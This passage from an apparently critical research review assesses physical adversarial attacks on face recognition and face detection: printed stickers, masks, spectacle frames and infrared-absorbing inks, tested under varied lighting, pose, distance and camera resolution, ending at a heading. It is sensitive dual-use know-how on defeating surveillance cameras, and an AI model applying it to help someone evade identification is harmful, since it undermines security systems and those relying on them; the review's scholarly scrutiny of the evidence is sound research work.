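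Liu and colleagues tested printed patterns around the eyes against five commercial services: Face++, Baidu, Aliyun, Tencent and Microsoft. In a physical test with the print on a real face, the similarity to the target ranged from 64% on Tencent to 85% on Face++. This test involved one attacker and one target, so it proves only that such a result can happen.

Their digital tests on 500 pairs of people include a control in which they pasted the target's own eye region onto the attacker. This gave an average score of 66% on Face++, and their strongest pattern raised it only to 75%. On Microsoft's service, the same pattern raised the average from 30% to 52%. When a pattern computed on one model works on another, part of the effect can therefore come from copying the target's eyes, and how much depends on the product.

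*Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (Singh, Araki and Kakizaki, 2022) does not belong in this group despite its title, because it tested only published network designs, although all three researchers worked at NEC, which supplies the Metropolitan Police. They altered photographs of faces rather than having anyone wear the patterns, then printed the photographs and photographed the prints. This imitated an attacker who submits a doctored picture when registering with a system.

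On networks that Singh and colleagues had not used for the calculation, their strongest method succeeded 4.74 times as often after printing as the conventional one. However, they printed about ten pictures for each combination of methods, all of which had already fooled a network digitally. Between 24% and 89% of such pictures still worked on paper, depending on the method. Because these rates exclude pictures that failed digitally, they overstate how often an attacker starting from scratch would succeed.

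## Lighting, pose and expression: controlled tests and infrared cameras

Distance, angle, lighting and expression all change at once as a person walks down a corridor, so a corridor test can't show which of these makes a pattern less effective. Laboratory tests can separate them by changing one condition at a time. The most detailed of these tests used a printed sticker on the forehead instead of a mask. In that test, the wearer's expression often mattered more than the brightness of the room.

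### A camera on a rail

In an earlier test, *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) put a rectangular sticker on the front of a hat. They computed a separate sticker for each of ten people aged 5 to 36, using the 100-layer ArcFace network and photographs of the wearer. Compared with a plain hat, the sticker lowered similarity to the stored embedding by more than 0.5 for most of them, and only one person's similarity stayed above 0.2. The drop was smaller for two children under ten, whose similarity was already lower in the plain hat.

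Four of the ten people then posed under three kinds of lighting and with their heads tilted or turned in eight ways. The similarity rose, but the sticker still had an effect. It worked best when the wearer leaned forward, and less well as the head came up and less of the sticker was visible to the camera. Each condition was tested with one pair of photographs per person, and Komkov and Petiushko call the test set too small for a firm conclusion.

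Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, wanted a test that others could repeat. Because people can't turn their heads by an exact amount, the researchers kept each participant still and moved the camera. The participant sat 50 cm from a custom-built, cross-shaped rail that carried the camera left, right, up and down. The viewing angle changed by up to 5° to either side and 2° up or down, so the camera moved up to about 4.4 cm sideways and 1.7 cm vertically.

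Ten people wore stickers 13 cm wide and 5.8 cm high. A ring-shaped lamp in front of the face provided three levels of brightness. The plan was to record six videos for each sticker, three with a neutral expression (one at each brightness) and three in normal light with a happy face, a sad face and an open mouth. The test produced 5,880 images, taken from about 168 short videos at about 35 frames each. Zheng and colleagues count the 35 frames as 35 poses, though all lie within a few degrees of a frontal view.

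The white-box attack targeted ArcFace. Without a sticker, the average similarity to the stored photograph was 0.92. It fell to 0.38 with a sticker made by the AdvHat method and to 0.31 with the new one. The new sticker did better on nine people and equally well on the tenth. Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.51, so they varied more with the wearer than with the method.

Neither group reports a success rate for dodging, because the rate would depend on the threshold. For this network, Komkov and Petiushko give thresholds from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches the operator accepts. If the corridor threshold of 0.38 applied to each person's average, the new sticker would hide nine of the ten people and the AdvHat sticker six, with a seventh person's average exactly at the threshold. Both stickers would hide all ten people at a threshold of 0.823.

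AdvHat did much worse here than in its inventors' own test. None of the ten people averaged below 0.28, whereas nearly everyone in the earlier test was at 0.2 or lower. Part of the gap may be because Komkov and Petiushko took a single photograph in the conditions they had used to prepare the sticker, while Zheng and colleagues averaged over frames from a moving camera.

Zheng and colleagues also don't report a blank sticker for comparison. It would probably have had little effect, since a plain grey rectangle on the forehead rarely defeated ArcFace in digital tests by Kaznacheev and colleagues. A more serious difference from CCTV is that the faces were easy to recognise. Bare faces averaged 0.92 in Zheng and colleagues' tests, against about 0.73 in the digital tests of the Zolfi mask. When a bare face is already a poor match, a pattern doesn't have to lower the score as much to prevent recognition.

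### Expression, light and repeatability

Zheng and colleagues calculated a basic version of their sticker from photographs of neutral faces in normal light, and a full version from four expressions with simulated changes in brightness. The table gives the lowest and highest average similarity for three people, with a bare face and with the full version of the sticker.

| Person | Bare face, three light levels | Sticker, three light levels | Bare face, four expressions | Sticker, four expressions |
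|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.36–0.38 | 0.66–0.83 | 0.18–0.38 |
| 7 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.29–0.38 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.34–0.38 |
| 9 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.79–0.93 | 0.43–0.54 |

With the sticker on, changing expression moved the similarity by up to 0.20 for person 4 and 0.11 for person 9, compared with 0.02 and 0.05 for changing the light. For person 7, light had the larger effect, at 0.09 compared with 0.04 for expression.

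Much of the effect of expression comes from the face itself. When person 4 looked sad, similarity fell by 0.17 with the face bare and by 0.20 with the sticker on. Opening the mouth made person 9's bare face harder to recognise, lowering its similarity from 0.93 to 0.82, but it also made the sticker less effective, raising similarity from 0.46 to 0.54. One possible reason is that the alignment software uses the corners of the mouth, so opening the mouth shifts the forehead within the aligned picture. But the other two people's similarity fell when they opened their mouths with the sticker on, and three people are too few to establish a general pattern.

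The full version gave a lower similarity than the basic one in every condition. Averaged over the three light levels, similarity fell from 0.49 to 0.37 for person 4, from 0.40 to 0.34 for person 7 and from 0.52 to 0.45 for person 9. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that simulating expressions and light makes a sticker more robust. But the gain was about as large with a neutral face in normal light, the only condition the basic version was made for. The wider simulation seems to have made the sticker more effective in general, and the evidence that it helps the sticker withstand changes in expression and light is weak.

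Scores for the basic sticker also varied between two tests under the same stated conditions, a neutral face in normal light. Person 4 scored 0.25 in one test and 0.50 in the other, person 7 scored 0.31 and 0.44, and person 9 scored 0.28 and 0.50. These gaps are larger than any effect of light in the table and larger than most effects of expression. Zheng and colleagues don't explain them. A new print, a slightly different position on the forehead or a change in the room could have caused them.

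The results for all three people shifted in the same direction, which suggests that something changed between sessions. If the AdvHat stickers and the new ones were tested in different sessions, part of the 0.07 difference between them could have the same cause.

### Teaching the software what a printer does

To account for colour errors from the printer and camera, Zheng and colleagues printed a chart of 512 colours and photographed it at 50 cm in normal light. They then trained a small neural network to predict how each digital colour would look in the photograph. While calculating a sticker, their software passes every colour through this network, so it evaluates the sticker using the colours the camera should record.

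On the chart, the network's typical error was about 3 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. On an actual sticker, the printed and photographed result differed from the network's prediction by about 20 levels and from the digital original by about 30, so the network removed roughly a third of the error. Some of the remaining error may arise because the network treats each colour separately, while neighbouring colours blur into each other in print and in photographs.

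Zheng and colleagues tested three people with and without this step. Using it lowered the similarity from 0.29 to 0.22 for the first, 0.38 to 0.32 for the second and 0.19 to 0.16 for the third. The improvement was modest but consistent. These results come from paper masks made and tested with one printer, one camera and one lamp. A fabric mask, or a camera with a different colour balance, would need a new chart.

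Their other change concerns the order in which the software deals with simulated conditions. Ordinary expectation over transformation treats them all equally. Zheng and colleagues start with the easy ones and give each condition a weight:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{L_i}{\lambda}$$

Here *L*<sub>i</sub> is the similarity under condition *i*, rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a high value means the sticker is failing. λ grows in stages. Suppose *L*<sub>i</sub> is 0.6 under one condition and 0.8 under another. With λ at 1.4, the weights are 0.57 and 0.43, so the easier condition has more influence. With λ at 3.5, they are 0.83 and 0.77, so the two conditions have nearly equal influence.

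In simulation, this ordering ended with a lower similarity for the one person shown, but the physical results don't confirm the benefit. The three people in the colour test wore stickers made without the ordering and scored 0.22, 0.32 and 0.16. In the main test, which used the ordering and otherwise the same method, the same people scored 0.27, 0.33 and 0.20. The differences are small enough to be session effects of the kind described above, but they give no reason to think the ordering helps on a real face.

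*Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) describes a later simulator that reconstructs the face in three dimensions and varies its tilt, its turn and the lighting, separately or together. According to *Face De-Identification*, the simulator gives priority to the conditions that matter most. The 2022 paper recommends it as a cheap substitute for physical attacks. Zheng and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since repeating a physical test changed the similarity by up to 0.25. Nobody has identified the cause, so a simulator can't reproduce it.

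### Larger changes of distance, brightness and pose

*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* tested larger changes of pose. Its method, FaceAdv, makes three small stickers for places such as the brows, the bridge of the nose and the folds beside the mouth. Ten students aged 20 to 25 sat in front of a webcam for 20 seconds per test. The software had to match each frame to one of 153 people and could not answer "unknown".

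The standard set-up was a distance of 50 cm, a brightness of 130 lux and a head facing straight ahead. The table shows dodging success rates when one of these changed. All the attacks were white-box, and the ArcFace model had 34 layers.

| Condition | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance 30 cm | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance 70 cm | 37.5% | 100% | 100% |
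| Brightness 30 lux | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness 250 lux | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Head turned 20° to one side | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Head turned 20° to the other side | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Head raised 20° | 76.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Head lowered 20° | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers' conclusion that the stickers work stably at different distances holds for CosFace and FaceNet, but on ArcFace the success rate halved between 50 and 70 cm. An attack can also weaken while its success rate stays at 100%, which average similarity would have revealed.

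Nearly all these rates are multiples of 12.5%, which is odd for a test with ten people and about 1,100 frames. The impersonation rates are almost all multiples of one twenty-fourth, and there were three people to impersonate. Both patterns fit eight wearers, each scored as a complete success or a complete failure. The drop from 75% to 37.5% would then be a drop from six people to three. If exactly three people's results changed, chance alone would make all three change in the same direction one time in four.

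The stickers used against ArcFace sat mainly on one side of the face. Impersonation succeeded in 4.17% of cases with the head straight, in 29.17% when that side faced the camera, and never when it faced away. A mask covers both cheeks, so turning the head one way should weaken its effect less, but a profile view still hides half of the mask.

The same study also tested printed spectacle frames, which its researchers made with an earlier method. The frames' success rate for dodging fell from 86.5% in digital tests to 50% in physical ones on ArcFace, from 99.5% to 50% on CosFace and from 93% to 62.5% on FaceNet. FaceAdv's stickers lost only nine percentage points on ArcFace and nothing on the other two. The researchers credit their three-dimensional simulation of the stickers, though the stickers also cover different parts of the face from the frames.

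### Conditions that a CCTV camera adds

In both studies the camera was within arm's length of a seated person, but a ceiling camera has a very different view. If a camera hangs 3 metres above the floor and a woman with her eyes at 1.6 metres walks towards it, looking straight ahead, it views her face from about 7° above at 12 metres and about 25° above at 3 metres. The angle would be 2°, as in Zheng and colleagues' test, only when she was 40 metres away. The lowered heads in the FaceAdv test are more like a ceiling camera's view, since a 20° angle corresponds to a distance of just under 4 metres, but nobody tested the steeper angles that occur nearer the camera.

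A view from above should favour a pattern on the forehead or hat. The AdvHat sticker worked best when the wearer leaned forward. The same view probably makes a mask pattern less effective, because the camera sees the chin and lower cheeks at a shallow angle and the nose may hide part of the pattern.

The lighting also made the tests easier. Zheng and colleagues' ring lamp lit the face evenly from the front, and the brightest FaceAdv setting, 250 lux, is dimmer than many offices. Neither test put a window behind the wearer, which can make a camera darken the whole face and flatten the pattern's contrast. The stickers also weren't tested under shadows like those a ceiling lamp casts below the brow and nose. Simulations that lighten or darken the whole picture don't prepare a pattern for being half in shadow.

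Nobody walked in these tests either. At 1.4 metres per second, a person crossing the camera's view moves 4.7 cm during an exposure of one thirtieth of a second, which would blur a 13 cm sticker by more than a third of its width. Walking straight towards the camera causes much less blur. Blur also removes detail from the face, so it could hurt recognition more than it hurts the pattern.

Both groups changed one condition at a time, but a passer-by can be in dim light, talking and looking down at a phone all at once. If each of these raises the similarity slightly, the three together might lift it over the threshold even if none would alone. Greater distance also leaves fewer pixels on the face.

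### How colours change at night

Many surveillance cameras don't record colour after dark. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (Niu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that by day, a filter in the camera blocks near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of what people can see. At night the camera moves the filter aside so that the sensor can detect this light, and lights the scene with infrared lamps around the lens, usually at a wavelength of about 850 nanometres.

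Infrared pictures lose colour for two reasons. The sensor's red, green and blue elements respond almost equally at 850 nanometres, so the image is grey. Many dyes and fabrics also reflect about the same amount of infrared, whatever their visible colour, so red and green patches that contrast strongly by day can come out the same pale grey. Niu and colleagues found that richly patterned clothes often look uniformly white.

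If the dyes in an adversarial mask behave like those in the clothes, the pattern vanishes in infrared and the camera records something close to a plain mask, which hid few people in the corridor. But the result depends on the ink. Black toner, for example, usually contains carbon, which absorbs infrared, so a pattern printed with it would keep at least its light and dark areas.

Niu and colleagues used materials that look very different from each other in infrared to hide people from software that detects human bodies. Their pattern prevented 87.93% of detections at night at distances of 3 to 5 metres, compared with 31.52% for clothing that was bright all over. The success rate rose from 76.22% at 3 metres to 96.36% at 5 metres, partly because the wearer's uncovered head, hands and feet are easier to see up close. The visible colour of the reflective material made no difference, so a wearer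 could look unremarkable by day and still carry a strong pattern at night. The test did not cover face recognition.

*AdvDyn* (2026) notes that patterns made for visible light don't work on thermal cameras, because these cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, not their colour.

### Printed glasses in the dark

At night, a face recognition system usually has to compare an infrared picture with an ordinary photograph. *The Invisible Threat* (George and Marcel, 2025) lists several advantages of infrared pictures, including less sensitivity to changing light and a better view through glasses and glare. Some researchers had also expected infrared systems to be harder to fool, because a grey image has fewer values for an attacker to change.

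Cohen and Sharif, in *Accessorize in the Dark*, tested this in 2023 with printed spectacle frames that covered 8% of the image. They attacked five versions of LightCNN, a network often used for infrared faces, and one version of ResNeSt, a network for ordinary colour images. Three of the LightCNN versions differed only in the number of people they could identify, which was 10, 100 or the full set of about 360. A fourth had been trained on faces with adversarial rectangles as a defence.

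Cohen and Sharif first printed a scale of greys and photographed it with an infrared camera. The camera recorded only values between 40 and 180 out of 255, so they added a penalty for anything outside that range. A pixel of 20 or 200 adds 20 to the penalty, and a pixel of 100 adds nothing. This serves the same purpose as Zheng and colleagues' colour chart, but is simpler because there is only one channel.

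Two men and one woman, aged 28 to 31, wore the frames in a dark room with infrared lamps around the camera. Cohen and Sharif took ten pictures of each person for each attack. The table gives the average success rates for attacks made with full access to the model.

| Model | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | 93.33% | 100% |
| LightCNN-DVG, all people | 100% | 96.66% |
| LightCNN-DVG, 100 people | 100% | 66.66% |
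| LightCNN-DVG, 10 people | 100% | 76.66% |
| LightCNN with defensive training | 96.66% | 36.66% |
| ResNeSt | 100% | 90% |

The frames prevented a correct match in 177 of 180 pictures. Defensive training barely helped against dodging, which still succeeded in 29 of 30 pictures. It appeared to help more against impersonation, which had an average success rate of 36.66%. But that average covers only three people, of whom one succeeded in all ten pictures, one succeeded once and one never did. With different people or targets, it could easily have been much higher or lower.

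Plain frames can't explain these results, because the participants wore ordinary frames in their unaltered infrared pictures, and the models were 91% to 99.9% accurate on a test set that included those pictures. But the test was small, with only three wearers in one room. The software also had no threshold and always returned the most similar person, so Cohen and Sharif didn't measure how often a system would return "unknown".

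The frames did much worse against models that Cohen and Sharif had not used to calculate the patterns. Frames made for the full LightCNN-DVG model dodged the original LightCNN in 63.33% of pictures and ResNeSt in none. In digital tests, these rates had been 98.82% and 38.67%. Printing and wearing the frames barely reduced their success rate against the known model, so a physical test on a known model can't show how much printing and wearing a pattern weakens it against other models.

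Head movement also seems to matter. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) reports a retest of these glasses with changing head poses, where they succeeded in 64.18% of cases on average. The paper also reports tests of an ink that absorbs infrared but is hard to see with the naked eye. Calculated patches of this ink succeeded in 82.46% of cases and random patches in 45.84%, so more than half of the effect came simply from having dark patches on the face.

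### Masks by day and by night

No published study appears to have tested a printed face mask under both visible and near-infrared light. Zolfi and colleagues report only the one corridor series and no night-time run. Cohen and Sharif tested masks against infrared recognition, but only digitally. They chose glasses for the physical test because the other accessories either had lower success rates or looked conspicuous. Their calculated mask patterns contained odd facial features, much like those on the Zolfi mask.

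A pattern designed to work both by day and at night would have to account for each ink's visible colour and its infrared brightness, which a designer can't choose independently with an ordinary printer. Recognition is also harder at night because the stored photograph usually shows the face in visible light, and this helps the wearer of any mask, patterned or plain. A system that runs around the clock might therefore fail to recognise someone in a patterned mask by day because of the mask's colours and at night, if it fails at all, mainly because the mask covers half the face.

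## Distance and resolution: tests against face detectors

In most laboratory tests the camera was less than a metre from the face. A CCTV camera is often several metres away, and at that range a face may cover only a few dozen pixels. The low resolution blurs a printed pattern but also makes the face harder to find and recognise, so distance can help or hinder the wearer.

### How many pixels a face covers

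If a picture is *N* pixels wide and the camera's horizontal field of view is θ, a face of width *w* at distance *d* covers this many pixels:

$$n = \frac{N\,w}{2\,d\,\tan(\theta/2)}$$

Dahua's *DH-IPC-HFW1431S1-A-S4* (2022) is the data sheet for a typical 4-megapixel camera, which has a resolution of 2,688 × 1,520 pixels and an 88° field of view with a 3.6 mm lens. At 3 metres the view is 5.79 metres wide (2 × 3 × tan 44°), which gives 464 pixels per metre, or 74 pixels across a face 16 cm wide.

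The table also includes the same camera's wider lens and a narrower lens from a related model, described in Dahua's *DH-IPC-HFW1431M-A-I1-B-S4* (2022). Each entry is the number of pixels across the face.

| Distance | 104° view | 88° view | 51° view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 56 | 74 | 150 |
| 5 m | 34 | 45 | 90 |
| 10 m | 17 | 22 | 45 |

The image has the same number of megapixels with all three lenses, but the narrowest lens puts more than two and a half times as many pixels on a face as the widest. Readers therefore learn little about a test from the camera's resolution unless they also know the lens and the distance. Nobody can calculate the number of pixels on a face in the corridor test without its distances.

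The formula assumes a lens that keeps straight lines straight. Wide-angle lenses usually squeeze the edges of the picture, which leaves more pixels for the centre. If the 88° lens gave each degree the same number of pixels, a face in the middle would cover 93, 56 and 28 pixels at the three distances, about a quarter more than in the table.

Common recognition models take an image of 112 × 112 pixels. With the 88° lens, a face is 112 pixels wide only at about 2 metres, and the software has to enlarge any face further away. At 10 metres, it has to produce 12,544 pixels from several hundred recorded ones, estimating the added pixels from their neighbours.

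IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), the second edition of the international standard IEC 62676-4, replaced the six pixel densities of the 2014 edition with seven. *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a guide from the camera manufacturer Axis, converts them into pixels across a 16 cm face. The last column of the table applies them to the 88° lens.

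| Level | What a viewer can do | Pixels per metre | Pixels per face | Reached within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | See whether something moves | 20 | 3 | 70 m |
| Outline | See its direction | 40 | 6 | 35 m |
| Discern | Tell people from vehicles or animals | 80 | 12 | 17 m |
| Perceive | Follow movements, without personal features | 125 | 20 | 11 m |
| Characterise | Judge type of person, gait and behaviour | 250 | 40 | 5.6 m |
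| Validate | Verify a known person | 500 | 80 | 2.8 m |
| Scrutinise | Establish identity with high certainty | 1,500 | 240 | 0.9 m |

Axis warns that these levels apply to people watching video and that software needs other definitions. Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025), an article by the standard's project lead, Michael Meissner, reports that 500 pixels per metre proved sufficient for most automatic face recognition. The example camera with its 88° lens provides slightly less than that at 3 metres and just over a quarter of it at 10 metres.

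The 2014 edition set its "identify" level at 250 pixels per metre, which this camera reaches at twice the distance. According to Meissner, that figure came from analogue television and did not account for compression or noise in dim light. An older installation could therefore have met the guidance and still captured faces too small for reliable matching.

NIST's border photographs averaged 38 pixels between the eyes. Adults' pupils are about 6.3 cm apart, so the example camera matches that resolution at roughly 2.3 metres. The miss rates NIST measured for plain masks are weak evidence of how the same software would perform on a face 10 metres away.

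### What happens to the pattern on the way

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, explain why a change of size weakens a pattern. When the pattern is further from the camera, or software shrinks the picture, each pixel records the average of several neighbouring colours, so sharp, small-scale contrasts disappear first.

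A row of four squares that alternate between black (0) and white (1) has the values 0, 1, 0, 1. Shrinking the row to half its size averages each pair into one pixel of 0.5, and enlarging it again gives four identical greys. A row with broader stripes, 0, 0, 1, 1, shrinks to 0, 1. Enlarging this row with ordinary interpolation gives 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, so the edge is softer but the stripes remain.

The Zolfi pattern has 112 columns, and a mask is about as wide as the face. With the 88° lens, one camera pixel covers about one and a half columns at 3 metres and five at 10 metres. The penalty on abrupt colour changes gives neighbouring columns similar colours, so averaging them loses less. Bagley and colleagues go further by grouping the pixels of their patches into larger areas of even colour, which keep their shape when the picture shrinks. They designed these patches against software that detects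 whole people.

Compression also removes fine detail. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) examines face pictures compressed to 1,024 bytes. At that size, a picture 64 pixels square has 2 bits for each pixel, one of 112 pixels has 0.65, and one of 224 pixels has 0.16. The smallest picture compresses cleanly but had less detail to begin with, while the largest becomes blurred or blocky. Before compression, the accuracy of strong recognition models levelled off at about 112 pixels, so the largest picture's extra pixels added very little accuracy and left far fewer bits for each pixel.

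Surveillance video can be compressed even more. A camera that sends 4 megabits a second at 25 frames a second uses 20,000 bytes per frame, or 0.04 bits for each of its four million pixels. Video software saves most of its data by copying the still background from earlier frames, so a walking person gets much more than an equal share of the data. But the fine texture of a patterned mask on a moving person takes a lot of data to encode.

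Coloured patterns have another disadvantage, because most video formats store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction. A face 22 pixels wide would have about 11 colour values across it. A pattern that relies on red next to green of the same brightness would therefore lose more detail than one that relies on light next to dark.

None of this shows how far away a patterned mask stops working against recognition. That distance depends on how much of the calculated effect comes from broad shapes and how much from fine detail, which Zolfi and colleagues don't separate. Their finished pattern resembles the lower half of a face, which suggests that broad shapes produce at least part of the effect.

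### Small faces are harder to recognise anyway

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) tested computer-generated faces, which let the researchers worsen one property of a picture at a time. They used an ArcFace model to search for each degraded face among 167 clean ones. About half of the people they searched for were in that set. They repeated the experiment 256 times with new samples.

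Missed matches increased as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common near the original quality and became rarer as quality fell. The highest rate of false matches was about a twentieth of the highest rate of missed matches, so a poor picture usually makes the software return "unknown" instead of a wrong name. Errors were more common for women and for Black people, and most common for Black women.

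Cuellar and colleagues set the software to compute an embedding even when it found no face. A working system would have stopped there, so it could lose more accuracy at low resolution than they measured. *The Impact of Image Resolution on Face Detection* (2025), which compares MTCNN with two newer detectors, notes that detectors also lose considerable accuracy on faces that are small, heavily covered or low-resolution, and a distant mask wearer's face meets all three conditions.

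This makes long-range tests easy to misread. Suppose that at 3 metres a system recognises 75% of bare faces, 50% of faces in plain masks and 5% in patterned ones, and that at 10 metres the figures are 20%, 8% and 6%. The system still recognises few people in patterned masks at 10 metres, but mainly because of the distance. The pattern itself lowers recognition by only 2 percentage points, compared with 45 at 3 metres. Researchers can detect this only if they also test bare faces and plain masks at every distance.

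### Patches on a surgical mask against MTCNN

Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, tried to make the MTCNN detector miss the face altogether. Zolfi and colleagues later used the same detector in their corridor test.

MTCNN runs three networks in sequence. The first proposes regions that might contain a face, the second discards the poor ones, and the third makes the final selection and locates the facial features. The first network scans the frame with a window of only 12 × 12 pixels. To find faces of different sizes, the software makes a series of smaller copies of the frame, usually scaling each to 0.709 of the previous one, and scans them all with the same window.

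A face 100 pixels wide shrinks to 71 pixels in the first copy, then to 50, 36, 25, 18 and 13, when it roughly fits the 12-pixel window. A face 22 pixels wide reaches about that size in two steps. The first network therefore always processes a face at about the same tiny size, whether the person is near or far. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues thought this could help MTCNN resist attacks, because small marks on a face vanish at that size.

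It also means that a pattern that works against the first network must consist of coarse shapes, which survive distance better than fine ones. But a face that covers fewer than 12 pixels can't fill the window in any copy, and the example camera reaches that limit at about 19 metres with its 88° lens.

Kaziakhmedov and colleagues considered attacking the last network or all three together, but chose to attack the first network's estimate of whether a region contains a face. This was the least demanding option, and in principle it is enough, because the later networks examine only the regions the first one passes on. Calculating a pattern for every resized copy of the frame would have taken too much computing power, so they traced which sizes contributed most to a successful detection and used three of them.

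The researchers computed the patches using pictures with several head positions and slightly different brightness. They also penalized black areas, which made the mask look less unusual. They printed the patches in black and white on an ordinary printer, then attached them to a surgical mask for one set of videos and directly to the cheeks for another.

The wearer appeared close to the camera, at middle range and far away, but the study doesn't give these distances in metres. Each result is an average over 1,000 frames, with a separate result for each reduction factor tried. Changing the factor changes the sizes at which the first network processes the face, so the separate results test whether a pattern calculated for three sizes still works at others.

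The detector missed the face significantly more often with patches than without, whether the patches were on the mask or on the cheeks. The study presents the probabilities only in a graph. Because the average covers all three positions, it can't show whether the patches failed at long range. Patches that hid every close face and no distant one might produce the same average as patches that worked moderately well at all three positions.

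Kaziakhmedov and colleagues also warn that their patches did not transfer well to people whose photos were not used to compute them. The patches were made for specific people, unlike the universal Zolfi mask, and the attack was white-box. The study doesn't give the number of wearers, so it shows that patches on a mask can disrupt this detector, but not how reliably.

### Patterns around the face instead of on it

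Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, altered the background and left the face untouched. In this field "remote" means that the patch is outside the face, not that the camera is far away. All their tests were digital, so they did not test any physical distances. They had online meetings and press conferences in mind.

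A patch beside a face has little influence on a detector that can find very small faces, because it uses only a small area around each face. Okano and colleagues therefore tiled the patch over the whole background, so that some of it was next to the face wherever the person stood. They also scaled the patch to the size of the face, giving it 5.58 times the face's area.

They also changed the aim of the calculation to shifting the rectangle that the detector draws, because it is hard to push a detector from "face" to "no face" without touching the face. A rectangle counted as correct if its overlap with the true one was at least half of the area the two covered together.

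The researchers compared two sets of video frames instead of different distances. One set comes from indoor recordings of people walking and contains many small faces. The other comes from press conferences and contains mostly large ones. The table gives the share of faces that each detector no longer located correctly.

| Faces tested | Pattern calculated on | MTCNN | S3FD | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
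| Small | Small faces | 82.9% | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| Small | Large faces | 82.9% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| Large | Large faces | 5.5% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Large | Small faces | 5.4% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

The attack did far better on small faces, but this doesn't show that a real pattern gets stronger with distance, because the software redrew the patch to suit each face and the pattern never lost detail as a printed one would. Small faces also fail the overlap rule more easily, as Okano and colleagues point out. If a rectangle 20 pixels square moves 7 pixels sideways, the overlap falls to 48% and the detection counts as a failure, though the recognition model might still receive most of the face. With a rectangle 100 pixels square, the same shift leaves an overlap of 87%.

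The 82.9% for MTCNN needs particular caution. The "true" rectangles came from another detector, S3FD, and the study gives no result for MTCNN on the unaltered pictures. MTCNN may miss some of those small faces, or frame them differently, even without a pattern. It also made 513 and 512 correct detections out of 3,000 with patterns calculated on two very different collections, which would be unlikely if the exact pattern mattered much.

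The loss of about a third for S3FD itself is more credible, because the boxes it drew on the unaltered pictures served as the reference. An older kind of patch, placed once at a random position, made it miss less than 1% of the small faces. But the new pattern covered the entire background and the old patch didn't. There was also no plain or random wallpaper for comparison, so it is unknown how much calculating the pattern helped.

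### Phones, a laptop and a surveillance camera

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, ran physical tests on face detectors whose software they could not inspect. Seventeen people wore two printed 5 × 6 cm patches on their cheeks in front of four phones, a laptop and a commercial surveillance camera of the kind that measured visitors' temperatures during the pandemic.

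Ma and colleagues designed the patches using three published detectors: MTCNN, PyramidBox and Facebox. For each detector, they used software to calculate a heat map of the image areas that contribute most to finding the face. They averaged the three maps and adjusted the patches until the average map was as even as possible instead of concentrated on the face. They expected this to work better on other detectors than a pattern aimed at one detector's decision. At 60 cm, using two detectors instead of one improved the success rate by 40%, and adding the third improved it by another 12%.

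The calculation started from eight photographs of the intended wearer, taken at 30, 60 and 90 cm, from three angles and in bright and dim light. The patches were therefore made for a particular person, although the attack was black-box with respect to the software.

The patches hid faces from the phones, the laptop and the surveillance camera, all of which detected the same faces when people wore no patches or patches with random textures. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with example pictures but give no success rate for any device, so their test shows that the attack can work on a surveillance camera but not how often it does.

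They do give rates for two published detectors, Light-DSFD and Yoloface, that were not used in the calculation. They took 200 pictures at each distance, at various times of day and from different viewpoints. The best result they highlight is 97.5% at 60 cm. Their patches beat those made with the Kaziakhmedov method at every distance.

Four videos of people moving their heads and changing expression provide the clearest evidence on distance.

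| Video | Frames | Frames with a detected face | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patches, 30 to 90 cm | 647 | 647 | 100% |
| Patches, 30 cm | 575 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Patches, 60 cm | 645 | 11 | 1.7% |
| Patches, 90 cm | 352 | 19 | 5.4% |

The detector found the face about ten times as often at 90 cm as at 30 cm. There is only one video per distance, and at 30 frames a second the longest would last little more than 20 seconds, so the exact ratio means little. But the direction agrees with another test by Ma and colleagues, in which six newer detectors all gave a patched face a higher confidence score at 90 cm than at 60 cm in good light. The team suggests that the camera captures the patch less clearly from further away, and that some detectors then shrink the picture and blur it more.

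Even the longest of these distances is very short for CCTV. On the example camera with an 88° lens, a face at 90 cm would cover almost 250 pixels, more than three times the number at 3 metres. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that long distances, poor light and blur could make their patches ineffective. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that patches against general object detectors also weakened with distance, as detection precision rose from 60% to 85% when the distance grew to 9 metres.

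Detection confidence was lower at 10 lux or less for both patched and bare faces, which helped the wearer. One detector, UltraFace, found no faces at all in the dark, so the patches did not cause its failures there. Black-and-white patches worked better than coloured ones, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the way light and camera hardware change colours.

They also worked a pattern into the design of a medical mask. Making the pattern look more natural only slightly lowered the success rate against Yoloface. The patches disrupted face unlock on three of the four phones, but not on the iPhone, which projects infrared dots to measure the shape of the face.

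### A missed face and an unrecognised one

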